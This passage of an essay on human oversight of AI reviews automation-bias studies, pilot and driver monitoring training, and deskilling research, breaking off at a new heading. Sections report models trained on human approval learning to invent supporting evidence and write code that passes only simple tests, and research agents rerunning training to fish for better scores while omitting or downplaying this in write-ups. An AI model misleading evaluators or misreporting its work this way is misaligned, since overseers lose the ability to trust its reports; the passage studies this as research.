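*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. With the costs in the example above, a veto with those rates would be worthwhile, with an expected benefit of 0.88 against an expected cost of 0.49. The experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Even when they noticed an error, they rarely changed their own ratings.

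The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes a worse result, in which ten expert reviewers judged fake reports about cyber threats to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones. Ten people are too few to settle much, but *h* equaled *f* in that experiment.

### How experience affects error-catching

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

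| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a hospital that measured only those cases would conclude that its juniors were as good as its seniors. The groups differed when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced readers were then wrong more often than right.

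These figures also give rough false-alarm and hit rates for the veto. Inexperienced readers who rated an image wrongly despite a correct suggestion must have rejected that suggestion, so their false-alarm rate was about 20%. Those who rated an image correctly despite a wrong suggestion must also have rejected it, so their hit rate was at least 20%. It may have been higher, because some readers may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating. Judging by the correct ratings alone, an inexperienced reader's disagreement with the AI was little evidence of whether the AI was right. For the very experienced readers, the false-alarm rate was about 18% and the hit rate at least 45%.

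Sánchez gives reasons not to apply the numbers directly to hospitals. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, they were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not how often this leads to a missed cancer.

A smaller experiment on brain scans found the same pattern. According to *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without an AI system that sometimes marked harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans with such features as unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 when they saw its false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed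 at 19. Expertise protected the last group, perhaps because they could inspect a mark and recognise what it was, though groups this small could also miss a modest effect.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined a set of images that included cancers the AI had missed. Their median sensitivity on those cases was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. They apparently took the missing mark as a sign that there was nothing to find.

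In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code, some of it with obvious defects and some with defects that caused no visible trouble. People who rated their own knowledge of Python more highly were more effective overseers, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Because participants rated their own skill, the correlation may reflect confidence as well as competence.

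Knowing about the danger does not remove it. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether the course helped.

### When training makes errors more convincing

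The hit rate depends on the AI as well as on the overseer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its answers more accurate or only more persuasive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well.

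In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer. Each evaluator had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other task, evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three set-ups the researchers tried, but hardly changed how often the model was right.

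The evaluators also became worse at rejecting wrong answers. In one version of the question task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65% after it. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. They also accepted wrong programs more often, by 18 percentage points.

Nobody had instructed the models to deceive. In the question task, they learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In a pilot, human evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed on harder inputs and were more difficult to read.

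The models were small and are now old, the evaluators had little time, and the programming reward was a deliberately crude imitation of human checking, so the experiment does not show how often current systems mislead people. But it shows that an organisation cannot measure its overseers' hit rate once and rely on the figure indefinitely. If developers use the overseers' approvals to train the next version of the system, the hit rate may fall even if the overseers are as skilled as before.

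### Judging AI research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which makes that research a demanding test of human judgement. Conference reviewers are a doubtful standard for judging it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that the machine learning conference NeurIPS has run two experiments in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a repeat of the process.

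Kirgis and colleagues therefore looked for better judges. They found researchers who had written two papers that were not yet public, and gave an AI agent the central question of each. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The original researchers graded its papers as if reviewing for a top conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

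The agents had done all the engineering without help. They debugged their equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed earlier work well enough to impress the reviewers. Their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own starting hypotheses. But they chose weak data, dropped their best ideas after small tests and ended with narrow negative findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, said an agent had made "a huge leap" by concluding that no useful signal existed after the few it tried had failed.

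The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Members of the core team had also publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Repeating one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced most of the same failures, but stronger models have appeared since, so the scores may soon be out of date. The grading requirements are more instructive than the scores, because the people who could judge the work with confidence had spent months answering the same question. Supervising routine research this way would run into the dilemma that Relins and Birks describe, because it depends on reviewers who have already done the work.

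Someone who reads only the finished paper has a harder job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

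Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. The models had repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would sometimes produce a higher score, and the records of their reasoning show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but that a person would have to check all of the work carefully. The researchers found the problem by reading the transcripts and examining the results, which goes well beyond reviewing a report.

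### Why one step may be impossible to judge

An overseer who approves the agent's work one step at a time may still face this problem, because the same step can be good or bad depending on the plan it belongs to.

Careful researchers, for example, repeat a training run to find out how much the score varies by chance, and they report the average. Someone fishing for a good result also repeats the run, but reports the best score. If a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the best of ten runs will average about 51.5. Each request to start another run looks the same in both cases. An overseer could fully understand and approve each of the ten runs and still help to produce a false result, because the misconduct lies in choosing which score to report after the runs have finished.

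Dropping an idea after a failed test is also normal. One agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues considered six approaches and dropped them all within the first fourteen hours of a run planned to last five days. Any one of those decisions might have looked prudent. To see the problem, an overseer would have needed to know that the tests were too small to settle anything, that more than 100 hours remained, and that better versions of the ideas were worth trying. The agents' own automated reviews included many of the reviewers' objections, but only among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

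The manager of the tool-hire firm made the opposite error when she stopped a migration that was going to plan. She needed to know where the copies were and when the website would start to read them to recognise the deletion as a correct step, and the log line that alarmed her included neither fact.

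## Supervising as a skill separate from doing the task

The tool-hire manager needed to know only a little about the migration plan to read its log correctly, and she could have learned that without learning to write database code. If people can learn supervision on its own, organisations could train overseers much faster than they train engineers or accountants. In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted the most bad advice, which may suggest that overseers need experience of doing the task. But people who have done a job for years have usually spent years checking it too, so their experience does not show which kind of practice helped. To find out, researchers have to give some people practice at doing a task and others practice only at watching it.

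### An experiment with an autopilot

In the late 1970s, Kessel and Wickens, two psychologists at the University of Illinois, compared steering with supervising in *The Internal Model*. Some of their 18 male students used a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target while random disturbances pushed the cursor about. Others watched a simulated autopilot steer the cursor. From time to time the computer made the cursor respond more sluggishly, so that steering it required planning further ahead. Both groups squeezed a trigger as soon as they noticed the change.

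| Group | First three days | Last three days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steered | Watched the autopilot |
| 2 | Watched the autopilot | Steered |
| 3 | Watched the autopilot | Watched the autopilot |

Each three-day period began with a day of training, and after every test trial the students learned how well they had detected the changes.

In the first period, students who steered noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched the autopilot, because the watchers could use only what the screen showed. Students who steered could also feel their own hand working differently to keep the cursor on target, and they could make small movements to test how the cursor responded.

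When the first group switched to watching, its members could no longer feel the stick, but they still detected the changes better than students who were watching for the first time. Their extra time with the equipment probably doesn't explain the difference, because the third group had just as much time in the laboratory and did not improve. Watching first did little to help students steer. Students who had watched first did somewhat better on their first test day of steering than beginners had, but the advantage disappeared by the second day and was not statistically reliable overall.

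Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, reported that people with steering experience relied on different perceptual cues when they watched than people without it. Steering apparently taught people what to look for on the screen, and three days of watching with feedback did not.

However, being at the controls does not always help a person notice a failure. *The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) reviews an experiment in which pilots made simulated landings in poor visibility, controlling some of the aircraft's movements themselves and leaving others to an autopilot. They noticed slow, subtle failures sooner in the movements that the autopilot controlled. The researchers' explanation was that flying by hand took up attention the pilots could have used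 to look for failures. The best monitor may therefore be someone who has learned the task but is not busy doing it, which is roughly the position of the second pilot in an airliner.

### Why pilots had to learn to monitor

Being able to do a task is not enough to supervise it well. Both pilots in an airliner can fly it, but they do not always monitor each other and the autopilot adequately. In 1994, the National Transportation Safety Board studied 37 major accidents and concluded that the pilots had not monitored or cross-checked adequately in 31 of them, according to *Plane & Pilot*'s *Monitoring What's Going On*. The study covered only accidents, so it does not show how often monitoring fails on ordinary flights, though it does show that qualified pilots can miss signs of danger or fail to mention them.

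In 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop slowed until it stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Sumwalt (2013), then a member of the National Transportation Safety Board, quoted the Board's finding that the crew's errors showed "the continuing need for specific pilot training on active monitoring skills".

Airlines used to call the pilot who was not at the controls the "pilot not flying". They now say "pilot monitoring", which describes what that person does. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), a report for NASA, quotes American guidance that the monitoring pilot should follow where the aircraft is and where it is heading, call out any deviation, and intervene if necessary. Some of the failures listed in the report happen after the pilot has noticed a problem. A pilot may see that the aircraft is too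 low and not mention it, or may mention it and then do nothing when the other pilot fails to correct it.

As cockpits became more automated, airlines also found that they had to teach pilots three kinds of knowledge that manual flying does not provide:

- **The automation:** what each mode does, what it will do next and when it will not work.
- **The pilots themselves:** how attention drifts when a machine is in control, and how easily people come to treat a backup alarm as their main way of noticing trouble.
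- **The changed job:** automation is a tool that the crew chooses to use, and in a team of people and machines, any member can be wrong.

There is a good case for teaching drivers of Level 2 cars the same things. A driver who knows that the cruise control depends on a radar sensor in the grille will be suspicious of it after driving through mud. A driver who knows how automation affects attention will not switch it on to cope with drowsiness. This knowledge doesn't improve anyone's steering, and the driving test doesn't cover it. But airlines select their pilots and retest them regularly, while a motorist can rent a car and drive off without any such checks. American airline crashes became rarer as this kind of training spread, but that does not prove that the training was the cause or that it would work as well for drivers.

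### What expert monitoring consists of

Mumaw and colleagues reviewed eye-tracking studies of airline pilots and found no pattern of eye movements covering the whole flight deck that trainers could teach as good monitoring. They also think it pointless to urge pilots to stay vigilant, because people's attention to a monitoring task can decline markedly within about 15 minutes.

In their account, monitoring means making sense of a situation. The pilot keeps a mental model of what the aircraft is doing and should do next, and uses it to decide which question matters most at the moment. The pilot then looks for evidence to answer that question, compares it with what they expected, and decides whether to act. For example, a pilot can't learn much from an altimeter reading of 9,000 feet without knowing what altitude the aircraft should have reached by then.

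Billman, Baron and Mumaw (2023), in *Cognitive Engineering in Training*, interviewed a dozen experienced pilots and give an example of monitoring skill. An airliner is approaching the point where it will begin its descent, but the autopilot is in a mode that will hold the present altitude even after air traffic control clears the aircraft to descend. A good monitor knows this, asks in advance whether the aircraft will descend, checks the mode and tells the other pilot that it needs changing. A poor monitor may look at the same display and see nothing wrong, because the aircraft should still be holding its altitude. The pilots said they had learned such skills from experience, not from training.

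NASA researchers have tried to teach pilots monitoring skills. Billman, Mumaw and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance*, put 19 first officers from a major American airline in a simulator. A colleague working with the researchers deliberately made mistakes, such as calling for the wing flaps while the aircraft was flying too fast. The researchers scored how well each first officer noticed and resolved the problem, from 1 to 4. The first officers then had an hour's training in asking questions and seeking evidence, and flew again with different problems.

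The average score rose from 2.80 to 3.23. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one did not change. Some pilots faced the harder set of problems first and others second, so the difference in difficulty should largely cancel out. But no group flew twice without the training, so some of the gain may have come from practice in the simulator.

Before the training, pilots with more flying hours did not monitor better. The correlation was negative (−0.41), although with so few pilots this could be chance. Every pilot had at least 4,100 hours, so the result does not show whether a beginner must learn to fly in order to monitor well. It suggests only that experienced pilots do not become better monitors just by flying more.

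A later study, Billman, Corry and colleagues (2025), *Initial Measures Show Web-Delivered Learning Module Improves Pilots' Monitoring & Anticipation*, moved the lessons online. Thirty-eight airline pilots took a multiple-choice test before the tutorial and another two days after it, and their average score rose from 53.9% to 80.0%. This study also had no untrained group, and the researchers have not yet tested whether pilots who answer the test questions correctly also monitor better in a simulator.

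All of these lessons were for qualified pilots. They show that people who can already do a task may still need to learn to supervise it, but they don't show that anyone can learn to supervise a task without learning to do it.

### Test drivers and ordinary drivers

Companies that test prototype driverless cars on public roads put a person behind the wheel to catch the cars' mistakes. A voluntary industry guide, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), gives this person the two duties of anticipating failures and controlling the vehicle when one occurs.

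Under the guide, candidates need at least three years' experience with a licence and must pass a driving assessment. They then practise on a closed course, where they learn stopping distances and how to keep control after a sudden swerve. They move on to the automation only after a written exam and a practical test. This stage includes the weaknesses of each type of sensor and the situations in which the system is likely to fail. The guide also advises recruiters to look for people who are interested in new technology but expect it to fail, and who keep expecting this as failures become rarer. For early testing, it recommends two people in each vehicle, so that one can concentrate on safety while the other helps to watch the systems and surroundings.

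This sequence fits what Kessel and Wickens found, since people learn to control the vehicle before they watch a machine do so. But the guide records what companies agreed was sensible and does not compare the training with any alternative.

Ordinary drivers get almost none of this training. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) reports that most learn about partial automation by trial and error. To find out whether drivers would accept something better, the researchers asked people to drive an electric car for 107 miles with its automation on, and left training materials in the car without telling anyone to use them. Half the drivers could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive lessons at set points along the route. All had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

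More than 80% of the drivers who were offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and drivers were more likely to use the lessons than the video or the flip-book. So drivers will take up training if it comes at a convenient moment. But the researchers chose a quiet route and safe places for the lessons to start, and they did not measure whether the lessons made anyone a better supervisor.

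### Which supervising skills carry over to AI

Pilots and test drivers learn several habits that an overseer of AI could use in almost any field, though part of each habit depends on knowing the particular work.

| Skill | What people can learn for any field | What depends on the field |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing how the system fails | AI systems may invent sources, leave things out or report success too early | Which failures are likely in this work, and what they look like |
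| Forming an expectation first | Writing down a rough answer before seeing the AI's | Knowing enough for the rough answer to be useful |
| Asking for evidence | Asking for a source, a test or a calculation instead of reassurance | Telling whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Escalating | Deciding in advance what to pass on, and to whom | Recognising a case that looks routine but is not |

General supervising habits can help people check work they couldn't do themselves. Suppose a pottery owner has learned from a short course that AI tax agents often make mistakes when a business keeps stock abroad. Before she opens the draft return, she notes that her German warehouse should affect it. She finds no sign that it has, so she asks the agent how it treated pots sent from that warehouse to German customers, and where the official guidance covers such sales. If the agent finds the right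 page, she may be able to see for herself that these are domestic sales. If it finds nothing that fits, she sends that one question to an accountant.

She would then have caught an error in a return she could not have prepared. But she would have asked the right question because someone who knew about tax had told her where to look. If the course had told her only that AI systems make mistakes, she might have asked for evidence of the German tax rate, which was correct, and felt reassured.

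Even a good description of a system's failures can be hard to use. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why an earlier attempt to teach people the failure patterns of language models did not succeed. It reports that the effect of teaching such patterns varied with the subject of the questions, perhaps because some descriptions are harder than others to apply to a given question. For example, someone who knows a model is weak at a certain kind of legal problem still has to recognise a problem of that kind.

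Asking for evidence has a similar limit. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of how universities might teach students to work with AI agents, proposes that agents' work should come with more evidence than human work, and that others should be able to check this evidence independently. Students should be able to explain what a change is for, justify what the agent had permission to do, interpret the test results and describe how they would recover if the change went wrong. A non-programmer could do some of this, such as asking for a recovery plan, but interpreting test results takes knowledge of software. The review therefore treats these skills as a reason to teach engineering fundamentals more deliberately, not as a replacement for them.

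Escalation seems the easiest habit to learn without expertise, but knowing when to escalate is hard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a multidisciplinary framework, counts flagging a case or passing it to someone else as a form of intervention, alongside correcting an output or halting a process. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who failed to fix a hidden defect in an agent's code still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. An overseer who escalates only when they feel unsure will miss many of the cases they should have passed on. Fixed rules, such as sending every sale from a foreign warehouse to the accountant, do not depend on the overseer's confidence, but someone who knows the field has to write them.

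### Evidence that the two skills differ

Some evidence suggests that using AI well is partly separate from being good at the task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with advice from AI systems, and found that the teams that were better at answering were not consistently better at using the advice. Strong teams tended to ignore correct suggestions, weak teams tended to follow wrong ones, and teams of middling ability balanced these two errors best. People also tended to trust explanations for superficial reasons, such as whether they contained quotations. To judge whether the AI was right, it was more reliable to check whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and whether its reasoning held together, and a short course could teach people to do this.

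Knowledge of the field still helps people reject bad advice, though sometimes only a little. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared trained tutors with members of the public recruited online on tutoring decisions. When the AI's answer was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the other participants 75.5%. When the AI gave only a written explanation of its reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

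### From steering a cursor to judging intellectual work

Kessel and Wickens' experiment can support only limited conclusions about AI. Their students were learning a hand-eye skill, and the cursor's movements revealed a failure within seconds. An overseer of a legal brief or a research paper has to judge its content, and may learn of an error months later or never. The students also practised for days, while professionals learn for years, and the failures were all of one kind. The experiment does show that practice at doing a task and practice at watching it can teach different things, and that one may help with the other without the reverse being true. We would need evidence from intellectual work to know whether the same holds there.

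The closest evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, as with the autopilot, experience doing the work was associated with better supervision, but experience delegating it was not. Self-rated Python beginners found and fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the study did not assign experience levels, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

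The experiment also gives some evidence that training might help. Participants completed the programming tasks in two rounds, and after the first round the researchers showed them which of their solutions were faulty. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. The researchers varied which tasks came first, so easier tasks in the second round should not explain the improvement. However, everyone received the feedback, so the improvement might have come from practice instead.

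Some of the extra caution may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but a single success may undo much of the effect of a warning. Koopman's driver, who stops expecting a missed stop sign after 999 correct stops, might relax much sooner than that.

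Most other studies of people supervising coding agents describe what skilled programmers already do. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers at work and divided their supervision into seven stages, including planning, monitoring, reviewing and fixing code by hand. They recruited only people with at least three years' experience, partly so that participants could judge the agents' output critically. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan its work, before there is any output to check, but it describes these practices as improvised and still changing. One participant in *ParallelPilot* (2026), a senior engineering manager, checked agents much as they checked junior colleagues, by asking whether the approach made sense as well as whether the work was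 progressing. The paper does not establish which habits of managing people suit agents and which would mislead.

None of these studies taught supervision to people who could not program. A direct test could copy the design of the autopilot experiment. Beginners would all train for the same number of hours, half of them by writing programs and the other half by reviewing an agent's programs, with feedback on every defect they missed. Both groups would then review new work containing hidden defects. If the reviewers did as well as the writers, organisations could train overseers without first teaching them to program. If the reviewers did worse, as the autopilot experiment suggests they would, overseers would first need to learn to write some programs themselves.

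## How the overseer's skill fades or never forms

If the pottery owner sends her question about German sales to an accountant, someone at the firm has to know the answer. But the firm may use an AI agent for the same work. People who learned the task can forget it, and those who join after the firm adopts the AI may never learn it, so a firm with competent overseers today may not have them in ten years.

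### Three overseers in one firm

In a hypothetical firm, an AI agent now drafts every tax return. One partner prepared returns by hand for twenty years, but now only approves the agent's drafts and is getting worse at spotting errors. A trainee who joined last year has never prepared a return without the agent. A tax specialist still works through hard cases by hand every week and has kept her skill, but the agent now handles cases that she cannot follow.

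All three approve work that they cannot properly judge. *AI as Teammate*, a 2026 article on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had, which is the partner's problem. It describes this as the most visible problem, because earlier assessments show what the person could once do, and as the simplest to treat in principle, by restoring the practice that AI displaced. The firm has no such record for the trainee, and may mistake the agent's good drafts for the trainee's progress.

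Practice can help the partner and the trainee because other people have reached the level they need by practising, but the specialist has already practised. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives figures for GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly. GPT-4's best result was 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%.

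If the expert's mistakes and the model's are unrelated, only the expert would be right on about 39 of 1,000 questions, and only the model on about 329. If a year of study raised the expert's score to 75%, these figures would be 45 and 235. The model would still be right in more than four out of five cases where only one of them was, so an expert who overruled it at every disagreement would introduce more errors than they corrected.

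The article recommends regular practice without AI and checking whether the overseer could still do the job unaided. That check is useful for the partner and the trainee, but the scientists who took the test had not lost any skill, and practice would not have kept them ahead.

People can also fall behind by taking on harder work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described using AI for work that had previously been beyond their reach. Practice can help them if it is work that other people can do.

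### How automation removes the practice

Bainbridge doubted that operators could judge a computer that was better than them at the task, and she also doubted that they could take over from it. People keep a skill by using it, and operators stop using theirs once a computer runs the plant. After years of monitoring, even an experienced operator may therefore be out of practice when the computer fails. Taking over also usually requires more skill than running the plant normally, because something has gone wrong.

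Bainbridge expected the next generation of operators to have a worse problem. The operators of early automated plants had once run them by hand, so the plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. Very reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Airline pilots are a good test of this argument because they learn to fly by hand and then spend years watching automation. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers at NASA and two Californian universities put 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average.

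The researchers first tested steering and reading the instruments. The pilots flew with the autopilot on, then by hand while a display told them how to steer, and then by hand without that display. Although only two pilots said they at least sometimes practised flying with all these aids off, the group stayed on course almost every time. In the arrival, the only phase of flight they also flew on autopilot, their errors were not significantly more frequent by hand. They had more trouble controlling their speed in a missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away.

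The pilots' thinking skills had held up less well. The researchers took away the computer that manages the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a paper chart. All had trained to do this, but none had kept it up. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, yet only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Four read out an altitude from the chart and then did not descend to it. Seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing. The pilots remembered how to use the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next.

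The researchers also switched off the warnings for failed instruments and introduced faults. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. The pilots could still notice a problem but had trouble judging it. Those who said they sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because they had rehearsed only a few familiar faults.

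Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the experiment does not show how much skill they had lost. A study published in 1971 partly fills this gap. Its pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

In the 747 simulator, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggested that pilots keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. But people who are easily distracted might navigate worse anyway.

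Overseers of AI have reason to worry about this pattern, because checking a tax return or a computer program takes hardly any hand skill. It is mostly a matter of knowing what should come next and recognising when a figure makes no sense, the kinds of skill the pilots had lost.

### Colonoscopists on days without AI

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the video during the procedure. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well doctors do without this help once they are used to it. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with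 those done without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 6-percentage-point fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

But the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might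 have changed their habits instead. The gastroenterologist Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, was most concerned about remaining differences between the two groups of patients. She also noted that nobody had reported how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided before AI was introduced. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites another objection, that the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall by a statistically significant amount. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, roughly the same proportion as the main result. The number of advanced adenomas did not change.

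Sánchez, reviewing AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, published June 2026) now provides some from a Norwegian trial. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

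| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's performance changed significantly between the two unaided periods. The trial included only six experienced and seven inexperienced doctors, so it could have missed a modest decline. The inexperienced doctors were also gaining experience over nearly two years, which could have masked a loss of skill.

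Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI before the final test, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish decline may therefore have been a temporary habit of looking less carefully. If so, doctors' attention would recover a few months after a hospital gave up its AI system. But most overseers work with AI every day, as the Polish doctors did, so their attention would not have time to recover if the system suddenly failed.

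### Learning a task with AI help

Several experiments in 2026 tested how AI affects people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, that tested how well they understood the library, read code and found errors.

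The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill an overseer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap to the mistakes that people without AI made and had to fix themselves. Using AI did not make the work significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

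Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all their code finished fastest and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored 65% and took only a few minutes longer. But these groups were very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn. The experiment lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it provides little evidence about what happens over a career.

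Experiments with simpler tasks have found similar effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people practised fractions with or without an AI assistant that knew the answers. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, those who had used it solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for the others. The drop was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. Those who had asked for hints scored about as well as people without AI. People used the assistant for only about fifteen minutes and already knew some fractions, so they may have lost motivation as much as skill.

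Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles and charged some of them points for AI help. People with cheap help improved less than people with no help, but the difference was only weakly significant. Improvement was more closely linked to how long people worked on a puzzle before asking for help than to how often they asked. People's results with AI also overstated how well they later did alone.

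An employer who sees only a trainee's AI-assisted work could overestimate the trainee's skill. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even if only one has learned anything. Yao's evidence from 10,419 competitive programmers is consistent with the idea that contests that prohibit AI can distinguish between them.

Changing the AI tool's design can also reduce the damage. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which ordinary access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed to guide students through the problems avoided part of this harm.

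### Do AI agents degrade their own overseers?

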